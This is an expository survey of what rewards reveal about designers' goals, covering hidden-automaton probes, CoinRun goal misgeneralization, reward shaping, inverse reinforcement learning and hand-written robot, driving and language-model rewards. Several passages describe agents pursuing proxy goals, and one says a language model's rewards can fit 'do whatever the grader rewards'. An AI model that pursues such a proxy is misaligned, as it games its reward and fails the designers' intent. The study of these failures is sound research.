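The four-digit lock has N = 4 digits with k = 10 options each, so the chance α of guessing the code is 1/10,000. If pretraining had raised the chance of each correct digit to one-half, α would be 1/16. Seeing the code would then convey 4 bits instead of 13.3, because the pretrained model would in effect already have the other 9.3. If the reward shows after every token whether the answer is right so far, the worst-case number of attempts falls from k^N to N × k, which is 40 for the lock.

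Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, so a better training method would not remove the problem in general. Their experiments on small synthetic tasks agree with the theory. On questions the starting model had almost no chance of answering correctly, rewarding the final answer left that chance at zero, while rewarding each token raised it. The proofs assume fixed features and a single correct answer, but real questions may have many acceptable answers and so a higher α.

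### Hidden automata

An agent can earn a reward without learning the rule that produces it. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested how often this happens using finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. An episode is a sequence of symbols. On average, the agent chooses half of them, and the environment draws the rest at random. The agent sees the symbols but never the state. At the end, it receives 1 if the automaton has finished in an accepting state, and 0 otherwise.

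One automaton, called parity, accepts a sequence if it contains an even number of 1s. An agent that keeps count can always succeed when it chooses the last symbol and succeeds half the time otherwise, so the best possible success rate is 75%. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, which is two-thirds of the best rate. Allchin computed the best rate for every automaton and scored each agent as a share of it.

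Allchin tested whether a network had learned the state by training a linear probe to detect it. The probe's score is its improvement over always guessing the most common state, divided by the largest possible improvement, so 0 is no better than that guess and 1 is perfect. The agents used a small recurrent network, which reads symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory. When Allchin trained the same kind of network directly on the correct states, it learned to predict them almost perfectly, so a low probe score in a rewarded agent means the agent failed to learn something it could have represented.

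The main test used 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. In 103 of them, which Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol ever sends two different states to the same next state, so the current state always depends on the whole history. Agents trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method, scored below 0.5 on the probe for 86 of these 103 automata, compared with 20 of the other 50. A more flexible probe changed few of these results. The sample includes many hard automata by design, so 86 out of 103 isn't the failure rate to expect on ordinary tasks. All seven automata that Allchin extracted from records of real business and hospital processes were learnable, but the one for the check digit in product barcodes was not.

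Larger counters were harder. These automata read the symbols as a binary number and accept it if it is divisible by k, which takes k states. Allchin compared agents that had only the reward with agents that also trained on the true state:

| States in the counter | Reward, as a share of the best possible | State information recovered, as a share of what the extra training gave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
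| 3 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.31 |

A shortage of information doesn't explain the failure at 11 states. Specifying an automaton with 11 states and two symbols takes about 90 bits: 76 for the transitions, 11 for the accepting states and 3.5 for the starting state. A random player passes about one time in 11, so each pass/fail mark has 0.44 bits of entropy, and 90 bits require at least about 200 episodes. A learner that could check every possible automaton against the record might need only a few hundred episodes, whereas each agent trained on about 384,000.

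The trouble seems to come from how training uses the marks. In parity, a single random symbol after the agent's choice makes odd and even equally likely again, so the final mark carries no information about that choice unless the learner combines it with all the later symbols. Allchin proves that, for an agent that doesn't yet react to later symbols, the training signal for an early choice shrinks geometrically with the number of steps that follow, and in parity it at least halves with each step. Allchin offers this result as a possible mechanism, and it doesn't prove that training must fail. The training method also matters. On parity, PPO reached about 79% of the best possible reward on average, while a weaker method under the same scoring rule was still at the level of random play after five times its usual number of updates.

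Small hints about the state helped much more. On the five-state counter, Allchin added a symbol at every step that showed the true state 10% of the time and was random otherwise. With the reward alone, the probe was 14 to 24 percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common state, depending on the set of runs, and the agent earned 50% to 72% of the best possible reward. With the hints, the probe's lead over guessing was 38 points, and the agent earned 90%. Also training the network to predict the hints raised the lead to 47 points, the same as training on the true state.

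The hints worked even though they carried less information than a pass/fail mark can. If there are five hint symbols, one per state, a hint matches the true state 28% of the time instead of 20%, and carries about 0.026 bits about it. Over an average episode of 18 steps, that comes to about half a bit, whereas a mark can carry up to one. But each hint is about the state at that step, unlike the mark, which depends on the whole episode. The agent couldn't have simply copied the hints, because a single hint is right too rarely to explain the probe's accuracy.

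### Finding the policy and representing the rule

On a combination lock, the best policy and the rule behind the reward are the same four digits, so a learner that finds one has the other. On an automaton, an agent can earn most of the reward without learning the rule. Allchin calculated how well an agent could do on a seven-state counter if it remembered only the last few symbols, in episodes of eight steps where it chose 80% of the symbols. An agent that remembers one symbol can earn 71% of the best possible reward, and one that remembers four can earn 96%. The agent that remembers four can't keep the count, yet its success rate is only about three percentage points below that of an agent that does. By the squared-gap rule, telling these two agents apart takes on the order of a thousand marks. Once an agent has learned the shortcut, training therefore does little to move it toward the full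 rule.

Agents nevertheless rarely earned high reward when the probe could not read the state. Of the 106 automata on which agents failed the probe, only two had agents that earned at least 85% of the best possible reward. The opposite mismatch occurred on an automaton that accepts sequences ending in 1000, where the probe read the state well but the agent earned only 41% of the best possible reward. To test whether agents used a state that the probe could read, Allchin edited their internal activity to represent a different state and checked whether their choices changed accordingly. In agents trained on the true state, choices did so in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with at most 21% for random edits of the same size. In agents trained on reward alone, the results ranged from no better than random edits to 47%.

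Pretrained language models complicate the test because they may represent the state before any reward arrives. Allchin gave Qwen2.5 models the same tasks as text, without describing the rule. On the five-state counter with eight steps, a probe on the 3-billion-parameter model identified the state 61% of the time before reinforcement learning, against 20% by chance, and training left the probe's accuracy about the same. In separate runs on the seven-state counter, some models reached nearly the best possible reward and then fell below random play, while probes could still read the state. For pretrained models, a successful probe after training is evidence that the reward taught the rule only if the same probe does worse on the model before training.

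Even a network that keeps the count perfectly has learned only the rule behind the reward, which designers with different objectives could share.

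## The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also earn full reward in training while learning a different rule from the one the reward is based on, if both rules score the same in every training episode.

### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, then jumps over obstacles and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play it from the screen image for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ended the episode, and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right end, next to a wall.

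The researchers then moved the coin to random places within the agents' reach. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

At least three rules fit every reward these agents received: reach the coin, reach the wall, and run right. To tell the last two apart, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions just left of the wall. So two parts of one system, trained on the same rewards, learned different rules, and neither was the designers' rule of reaching the coin.

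A coin in the middle of a level can still end up in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which an agent trained with the coin at the end got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the visible coin a little less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the agents may have had a weak tendency to go for the coin.

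Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though running right would rarely have failed. If an agent that runs right gets a moved coin 59% of the time, it fails in at most 41% of those levels, or about 0.8% of all episodes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that replicated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

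When the rewards fit more than one goal equally well, something else about the learner determines which goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following color rather than shape, although nothing in its rewards favored either. A language model's rewards can likewise fit both the designer's intended rule and the rule "do whatever the grader rewards" equally well.

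### Waiting for a disagreement

Two candidate objectives separate only in episodes where they would give different rewards. Suppose a learner thinks "reach the coin" and "run right" equally likely, and the two disagree in 1 episode in 1,000. On average it takes 1,000 episodes to reach the first telling one, and about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of having seen one. If q is the disagreement rate and the rewards contain no errors, the expected information about which objective is right after n episodes is

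1 − (1 − q)ⁿ bits

With q = 0.001, that is 0.1 bits after 100 episodes, 0.63 after 1,000 and 0.95 after 3,000. Over those 3,000 episodes, an agent that succeeds half the time could collect up to 3,000 bits about when to jump and which enemies to avoid, which would help it play but wouldn't shorten its wait.

An ideal reasoner that has both rules in mind needs only one episode that tells them apart. Policy-gradient training needs many more, because each episode changes the weights only slightly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy goal falls short on the true one. It proves that if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the shortfall at which training stops, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can pass as a success.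 For example, if scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average, a policy that fails every distinguishing level will still pass if such levels make up 1% of training. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it.

In one experiment, a simulated mouse had to reach cheese that usually lay in the corner of a maze. The researchers varied the share of levels in which the cheese lay somewhere else, from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until the share was about 10%. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough for the mouse to learn to pursue the cheese instead of the dish.

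Searching for disagreements works better than waiting for them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues added an adversary, a program that picks levels where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible one. An agent that ignores the cheese does badly wherever the cheese isn't in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels. The most flexible adversary, given the exact best score for each level, prevented misgeneralization at every nonzero share of such levels they tested. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. The method also needs a reward that is correct in the unusual levels, so the designer must already have decided what should happen there.

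The adversary makes training safer by making the rewards reveal more about the objective. A designer who wanted to keep the objective secret could instead avoid every episode in which the objective conflicts with a simpler rule, but the agent might then learn the simpler rule.

### Different rewards, same best behavior

Some reward functions always lead to the same optimal behavior, so even unlimited data on that behavior can't distinguish them. A reward equivalence class is a set of reward functions that can't be distinguished using a given kind of evidence or in a given use. When the evidence is optimal behavior, a few kinds of changes to a reward function never affect it.

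Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best way to play. For example, the coin could be worth 20 instead of 10, as long as every other reward doubled too.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step can also leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but only under certain conditions. Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its value, where γ is a number below 1. If episodes go on forever, adding c to every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the total of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. It also stays the same if all episodes have the same length. In CoinRun, however, the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. With an extra 0.1 per step, and ignoring discounting, reaching the coin in 100 steps would earn 20 (10 for the coin and 10 for the steps), while wandering for 1,000 steps would earn 100.

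The third change is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal. In this method, the designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s, and adds to each move from s to s′ the term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A small level shows why this is safe. Its three states are the start, a ledge, and the end of the episode. From the start, the agent can take a small coin worth 5, which ends the episode, or climb to the ledge for no reward. From the ledge, it can take a big coin worth 10, which also ends the episode, or climb back down for no reward. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 on the ledge and 0 in the other two states.

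| Move | Original reward | Shaping term F | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: take the small coin | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Start: climb to the ledge | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Ledge: take the big coin | 10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| Ledge: climb down | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 |

Under the original reward, climbing and then taking the big coin is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the new one, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. The small coin is worth 5 in both cases, so the best plan is the same. But the two rewards look as if they came from designers with different goals, because the first is given for taking the big coin and the second for reaching the ledge.

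The shaping terms cancel along any route, leaving only −Φ(start), which is the same for every plan. They cancel because each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted, with the same discount, when it leaves. The end state must have a potential of 0, or the final term would not cancel. Adding a constant is the special case in which every state has the same potential, and it fails when episodes can end because the end state would then have a nonzero potential.

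Extra rewards that don't come from a potential can change the best behavior. If the designer adds a reward of 3 for every climb to the ledge and no penalty for climbing down, climbing up and down forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or 15.8, while climbing once and taking the big coin is worth 12. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in shaping to rewards of this sort. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential-based terms are the only additions guaranteed to leave the best behavior unchanged. In a particular environment, many other changes are harmless. In the small level, for instance, raising the big coin's value to 50 wouldn't change the best plan.

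### Learning from behavior alone

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described the set of all rewards that would make a given policy optimal. The set is large and always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviors are equally good. Someone who watched an agent climb to the ledge and take the big coin, and who knew that only the coins gave reward, could conclude that the big coin was worth at least 1.11 times as much as the small one. They couldn't tell whether it was worth twice as much or a hundred times as much.

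An agent that makes occasional mistakes reveals more, if the observer knows how its mistakes work. In a common model, the agent chooses better actions more often but sometimes picks worse ones, and costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much it costs. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards fit such an agent:

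reward(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

Here π(a | s) is how often the agent takes action a in state s, λ measures how noisy its choices are, and v can be any function that assigns a number to each state. The last two terms together form a shaping term with potential −v. An environment with n states and k actions per state has n × k unknown rewards, but the frequencies in each state must add up to 1, so the observer gets only n × (k − 1) independent numbers from the behavior. One number per state stays unknown however long the observer watches. The small level has four rewards and two independent frequencies, which leaves the potentials of the start and the ledge undetermined.

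Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed watching the same agent in several environments as a partial remedy. They distinguished representational ambiguity from experimental ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no choice in any of their environments, which never end. Experimental ambiguity arises when the observed environments don't separate two rewards that would lead to different behavior elsewhere. They proved that an observer who can choose the environments freely needs only a small number of them to remove experimental ambiguity. They assumed that the agent always acts optimally and that its reward depends only on the state it reaches. Moving the coin in CoinRun removes the same kind of ambiguity, although there the learner, not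 an observer, had been unable to tell the rewards apart.

Changing how much the agent discounts the future can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behavior. Suppose γ falls from 0.9 to 0.4 in the small level, so the agent values future rewards much less. Under the original reward, the big coin is now worth only 0.4 × 10 = 4 from the start, so the agent takes the small coin for 5. Under the shaped reward, climbing still gives a reward of 9 immediately, so the agent climbs. Cao and colleagues proved that, when an agent's level of noise is known, observing it under two discount rates or in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant.

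What an observer learns about a reward in one environment may also not hold in another. If a move has several possible outcomes with different rewards, an observer can learn only the move's average reward from behavior. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023) that when the probabilities of those outcomes change, a reward that fits all the old behavior can give the move any average reward.

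### Learning from the reward values

A system in training gets more information than an observer of behavior, because the rewards are part of its training. A learner that records the reward for every move can tell the two versions of the small level apart after one climb, which gives 0 in one and 9 in the other. It can also detect scaling, constants and shaping. If anything, shaping then reveals more about the designer, because the potentials show which intermediate steps the designer thought would lead to the goal.

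Much of this information is lost if the learner gets only one score per episode. Skalse and colleagues proved that even the exact totals of all possible episodes determine the reward only up to shaping in which the starting states have potential 0. For example, each route from the start of the small level earns the same total under both rewards. Rewards for moves that no episode can reach also stay unknown.

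| What the learner sees, with unlimited data | What it still can't determine |
|---|---|
| The best behavior in one environment | Which of all the rewards that make this behavior best is the true one |
| Noisy behavior in one environment, with the noise level known | The potential of each state, and how a move's reward varies with its outcome |
| The total reward of every possible episode | Shaping with potential 0 at the start, and rewards for unreachable moves |
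| The reward for every move it makes | Rewards for moves it never makes |

The last row matters most for real training. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent never learned what reward it would get for reaching the end without the coin. More generally, a policy explores only a small part of what is possible, and less as it improves. GRPO also discards some of the information in the rewards, because it removes any constant offset and scale before the reward affects the weights.

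Even a complete list of rewards for every possible move would not reveal the designer's objective. CoinRun's original makers built the game to measure how well trained agents generalize. Langosco and colleagues used the same reward of 10 for the same coin to find out whether agents would learn the wrong goal. Neither group particularly wanted coins, and an agent could not tell which purpose its reward served, however long it played.

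### A person's goals and a person's mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning has to assume something about how the observed agent turns its goals into actions, and with people that assumption is usually wrong in some way. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example based on hyperbolic discounting, which fits human choices better than γᵗ does. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit afterwards has a reward of 30. A person who divides a reward t steps away by 1 + t values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, and joins. Once they have joined, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they don't exercise. An observer could conclude that the person likes buying memberships and dislikes exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that, with this kind of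 discounting, behavior generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to work out the best policy.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who knows exactly how a person would behave in every situation but doesn't know how rational the person is. It models the person as a reward function and a planner, which turns any reward function into behavior and includes all the person's biases. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function, so behavior alone can't rule out any goal. Watching the person in more environments helps when the person is rational, but it doesn't necessarily help here.

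The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that it favors the wrong pairs. Take someone who climbs to the ledge and takes the big coin. Several pairs explain this:

- The person wants the big coin and plans well.
- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behavior regardless of the reward.
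- The person's reward is 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid the big coin and plans in exactly the wrong way.

A short program can build the second and third explanations from a description of the behavior. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so no other explanation can be much shorter than these two. The fourth is the first with a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner, so it is barely longer. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

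A realistic account of a person is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which actions were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it, pointing to the many details of human bias and to people's disagreement about what counts as rational. Their results also depend on the programming language used to measure length, because a contrived language could make the true explanation the shortest. They conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People constantly judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree, so they must share such assumptions.

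### Designers' mistakes

The same argument applies when a learner knows a designer only through a reward. The reward function takes the place of the person's behavior, and the process by which the designer turned an objective into that reward takes the place of the planner. The CoinRun reward could come from someone who wanted the agent to collect coins and carelessly put them all in the same place, someone who wanted the agent to run right and used the coin as a finish line, or someone who wanted the agent to avoid coins and got the sign wrong. All three would produce the same rewards in every episode.

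How much the reward reveals depends on what the learner assumes about designers. Suppose it starts out thinking that its designer is equally likely to want coins collected or avoided, and then sees a reward of 10 for a coin. If it assumes that half of designers get the sign wrong, the reward gives it no information about which the designer wants. If it assumes that 99% get the sign right, the reward gives it 1 − H(0.01), or about 0.92 bits.

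Several differences between designers and the people in the theorem weaken the argument. One is that designers write a reward to get a certain behavior and usually check whether it worked. They would quickly notice a wrong sign, so an objective and its exact opposite are not equally plausible in practice. However, this reply relies on the normative assumption that designers want roughly what they keep rewarding. It also does little to separate closer rivals, such as coins and finish lines.

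A language model may already have such assumptions when training begins, because its pretraining text is full of people stating their goals, admitting mistakes and explaining why they built things. The theorem applies to this text too, since writing is behavior and someone could have written every word with the opposite intention. But the theorem only rules out deriving the assumptions from observation alone, so a model could still interpret people roughly as other people do. How well it infers a designer's objective is therefore a question for experiments. Hand-written rewards for robots and cars give a more direct test, because researchers there have built learners with an explicit model of how designers choose rewards.

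A learner can score well in familiar situations without working out the designer's objective, but the objective matters when the situation changes or when the learner has to predict what the designer will do next. A designer who wanted coins collected would change the levels after seeing the agent run past a coin, while a designer who wanted the agent to run right would leave them unchanged. Coins in new places in the next batch of levels would therefore be evidence about the objective, even before the learner received a reward.

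## Hand-written rewards for robots and cars

CoinRun gave a single fixed reward for touching a coin. Reward designers for robots and cars usually add up several terms, such as speed, effort and collisions, and write a separate rule for when an episode ends. They have a reason for each of these choices, so a learner could find out more about their objectives from them than from CoinRun's reward. But some of the reasons have little to do with what the designer wants.

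### A hopping robot

Hopper is a standard test in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. In the version that Gymnasium, a widely used library of such tasks, documents, the robot's reward on each step is

reward = forward speed + 1 − 0.001 × (sum of the squared motor commands)

The 1 is a bonus for being "healthy", meaning the robot hasn't fallen. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps and ends early if the robot becomes unhealthy. In another version of the task, MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.hopper*, a healthy robot must keep its torso above 0.7 meters and tilt it by no more than 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

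| Part of the design | Size | What it suggests about the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | 1 point per step at 1 meter per second | Wanted speed, and had no destination in mind |
| Bonus for staying up | 1 point per step | Feared falls, or expected many of them early in training |
| Cost of effort | At most 0.003 points per step | Slightly disliked wasted effort or jerky movement |
| End of the episode after a fall | All later rewards | Thought a fallen robot couldn't recover, or wasn't worth simulating |

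The reward for staying up for one step offsets the penalty for 333 steps of full effort from all three motors, so the designer either hardly cared about effort or penalized it only to discourage thrashing.

The bonus for staying upright looks unnecessary for a robot that can already hop, because it would lose all its later speed rewards if it fell. But without the bonus, a robot that can't yet move forward would earn about zero whether it stood or fell. The bonus gives it 1,000 points for standing still for a whole episode, which suggests that the designer expected learning to be hard. Unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus can also change the best way to hop, because a cautious robot that stays up longer collects more of it.

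MushroomRL's version also ends the episode if any of the robot's other measurements goes beyond ±100. A working hopper should never get near that value, so the rule probably guards against simulator errors. A learner that encountered it would find out something about the designer's software but not the designer's goals.

These rewards have decimal places, so each can carry much more than one bit. A learner that recorded its speed, motor commands and reward could work out all three weights from three suitable steps. One fall would locate the height limit to within the distance the torso drops in a step. In Gymnasium, each of the robot's steps consists of four simulation steps and lasts about 0.008 seconds, so a torso falling at 1 meter per second would drop about 8 millimeters. The learner would need more falls to tell the height limit from the tilt limit. As in CoinRun, the reward still wouldn't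 show the task's purpose, which is usually to compare learning algorithms.

### The sign of a reward

When an episode can end early, the sign of the rewards can matter more than anything else about them. A constant positive reward on every step, like the extra 0.1 in the CoinRun example, favors making the episode last as long as possible, and a constant negative one favors ending it as soon as possible.

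Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this effect in adversarial imitation learning. In this method, a classifier learns to tell an expert's moves from the learner's, and the learner earns more when its moves look like the expert's. If D is the probability that the classifier assigns to a move being the expert's, researchers commonly use one of three rewards:

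| Reward | Sign | Effect on the learner |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Always positive | Encourages it to keep the episode going |
| log D | Always negative | Encourages it to end the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either, but mostly negative early in training | Often makes it quit early |

To test how much a hopper could learn from the reward's sign alone, Kostrikov and colleagues trained one with the always-positive reward and an untrained classifier that gave 0.5 for every move. The hopper therefore got the same reward on every step and no information from the expert. It still scored about 1,000 on the task's real reward, about a third of the expert's score. A hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores about 1,000. A constant reward has zero entropy, so all the information came from when the episodes ended.

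An always-positive reward can also prevent a learner from copying an expert who finishes quickly. In a small example, the expert goes from the start to a middle state and then to the goal. A well-trained classifier gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the last, and zero for going back from the middle to the start, which the expert never does. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route is worth 0.30 + 0.99 × 0.48 = 0.77. A learner that goes back to the start once and then repeats the route gets 1.06, more than the expert. A simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible also failed completely with an always-positive reward, despite 600 human demonstrations.

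Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by also learning a reward for the state after an episode ends, which earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. The designers of those methods had probably not meant to express a preference about survival. A learner that inferred from a positive reward that its designer wanted long episodes would have been right about Hopper but wrong about the robot arm.

### A language model's length limit

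Designers of rewards for language models also use extra terms and penalties. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to play tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, solve puzzles, and complete household and shopping tasks in text. The total reward for an episode had three parts:

- 10 points for success, −10 for failure, and 0 for anything else, such as a draw.
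- A penalty of 0.5 for an invalid move.
- A length penalty, which is zero up to half the maximum response length and then rises in a straight line to its full value at the maximum.

The penalty for invalid moves reveals little in tic-tac-toe, because the prompt already explains which moves are valid. Its size shows only that the designers considered an invalid move a minor fault, since it takes 20 of them to cancel out the reward for a win.

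The length penalty is more revealing because the playing prompt doesn't mention length. In tic-tac-toe, the maximum response is 3,072 tokens and the full penalty is 2 points, so a response of 1,920 tokens loses 0.5 points and one of 2,304 tokens loses 1. A learner could draw a line through these two penalties and find that it reaches zero at 1,536 tokens. If it had also learned that designers often start such penalties at half the maximum length, it could infer the limit of 3,072 without ever reaching it. The limit is therefore part of the information that the rewards add to the tasks.

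In practice, the model gets this information slowly. Training uses the total reward, which combines a penalty of 0.5 with a result that varies between −10 and 10. By the squared-gap rule, detecting a difference of 0.5 against noise of about 10 takes on the order of (10/0.5)², or 400, episodes. Over that time, the model could learn to write shorter responses without representing any limit.

Yang and colleagues also had the model play three episodes in a row against the same opponent, and they trained it on the change from the previous episode's total rather than on the total itself. Losing the first episode and winning the second gave rewards of −10 and 20. Before discounting, the three changes add up to the last episode's total, which suggests that the designers mainly cared how well the model played after it had studied its opponent. This is closer to an objective than anything the penalties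 reveal.

### What driving rewards imply about crashes

A reward with several terms implies trade-offs between outcomes, whether or not its designer thought about them. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) calculated some of these trade-offs for published self-driving research. They reviewed 19 publications and examined ten closely, nine of which gave enough detail for the calculation. For each of the nine, they estimated the total reward of three trips: one in which the car arrives, one in which it crashes halfway, and one in which it never leaves its parking space.

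Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions ranked the crash higher. The other two ranked the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash they would accept. They looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrive) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

where G is the total reward of a trip. In a task about crossing an intersection, a crash was worth −10.1, staying put −1 and arriving 0.8. Solving for p gives 9.1/10.9, or 0.835, which is about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 meters long, so including the half-finished trip, the car would travel about 0.11 kilometers per collision. A car that drove any better than this would earn more by driving than by waiting.

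| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | A collision costs as much as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | Ten arrival bonuses |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 0.2 seconds of driving |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | Overtaking 20 cars |
| City streets | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 0.02 millimeters of progress |

The last figure comes from a reward that gives 1 point per meter and subtracts 0.00002 points for total damage to the car. A crash also ends the episode, so the lost progress discourages crashing more than the penalty does.

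Under the most cautious of the nine reward functions, a collision every 1.02 kilometers would be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often. The totals depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, but different assumptions would hardly close a gap of that size. One of the seven reward functions that favored crashing came from a racing video game, where real-world safety doesn't apply.

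The way these designers chose the numbers explains their tiny collision penalties better than indifference to crashes does. Eight of the research groups described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A designer who works this way can keep a tiny penalty without noticing what it implies. A learner that assumed the designers had written exactly what they wanted would conclude that they hardly minded crashes.

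A small crash penalty also has a practical use. An untrained driving policy crashes on nearly every trip, so a large penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this is a problem but suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The small penalties are therefore better evidence of designers' worry that the car would never move than of how bad they thought a crash was.

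Other terms reward a way of driving instead of a result. In 13 of the 19 publications, the designers rewarded habits such as staying near the center of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These terms show what the designers believed about good driving, but a learner can't easily tell them apart from goals. None of the eight closely examined publications that used such terms stated which parts of the reward were hints rather than goals. A car that treats avoiding lane changes as a goal has a reason to stay in its lane when a pedestrian nearby is behaving unpredictably. One research group noticed that its racing car took worse lines through corners because the reward kept it in the middle of the track.

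Even a reward term for a real goal can imply something its designer doesn't believe. Suppose a car's reward is proportional to the share of its route it completes. One taxi service always drops its passengers exactly halfway, and another cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Both get the same average reward, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the one that cancels. They suggest giving every outcome a monetary value to avoid unintended trade-offs like this, and note that the US Department of Transportation already values preventing one expected death at $11.6 million. A reward built from such values would reveal much more about what its designers wanted, because they would have chosen the trade-offs deliberately.

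### How people write rewards

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them graduate students, design a reward for a small game in which food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

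Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise would have matched the task exactly, and the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added something else, usually a reward for not being thirsty, and 53% ended up with a reward for which the best strategy failed at the task in at least one layout.

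The most common cause was that people rated how good each situation was and forgot that the agent adds up rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. This is a plausible ranking of the situations, but as a reward it makes drinking forever the best strategy, because the agent can collect the 0.3 repeatedly without having to find food.

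Booth and colleagues gave all 30 participants the same objective, so the differences between the participants' rewards carried no information about it. In a separate experiment, the researchers considered 5,196 possible rewards for the game, so a choice among them could carry up to 12.3 bits. In the study with participants, those bits would have reflected their habits, mistakes and guesses. After settling the values for the best and worst situations, one participant said of another value, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

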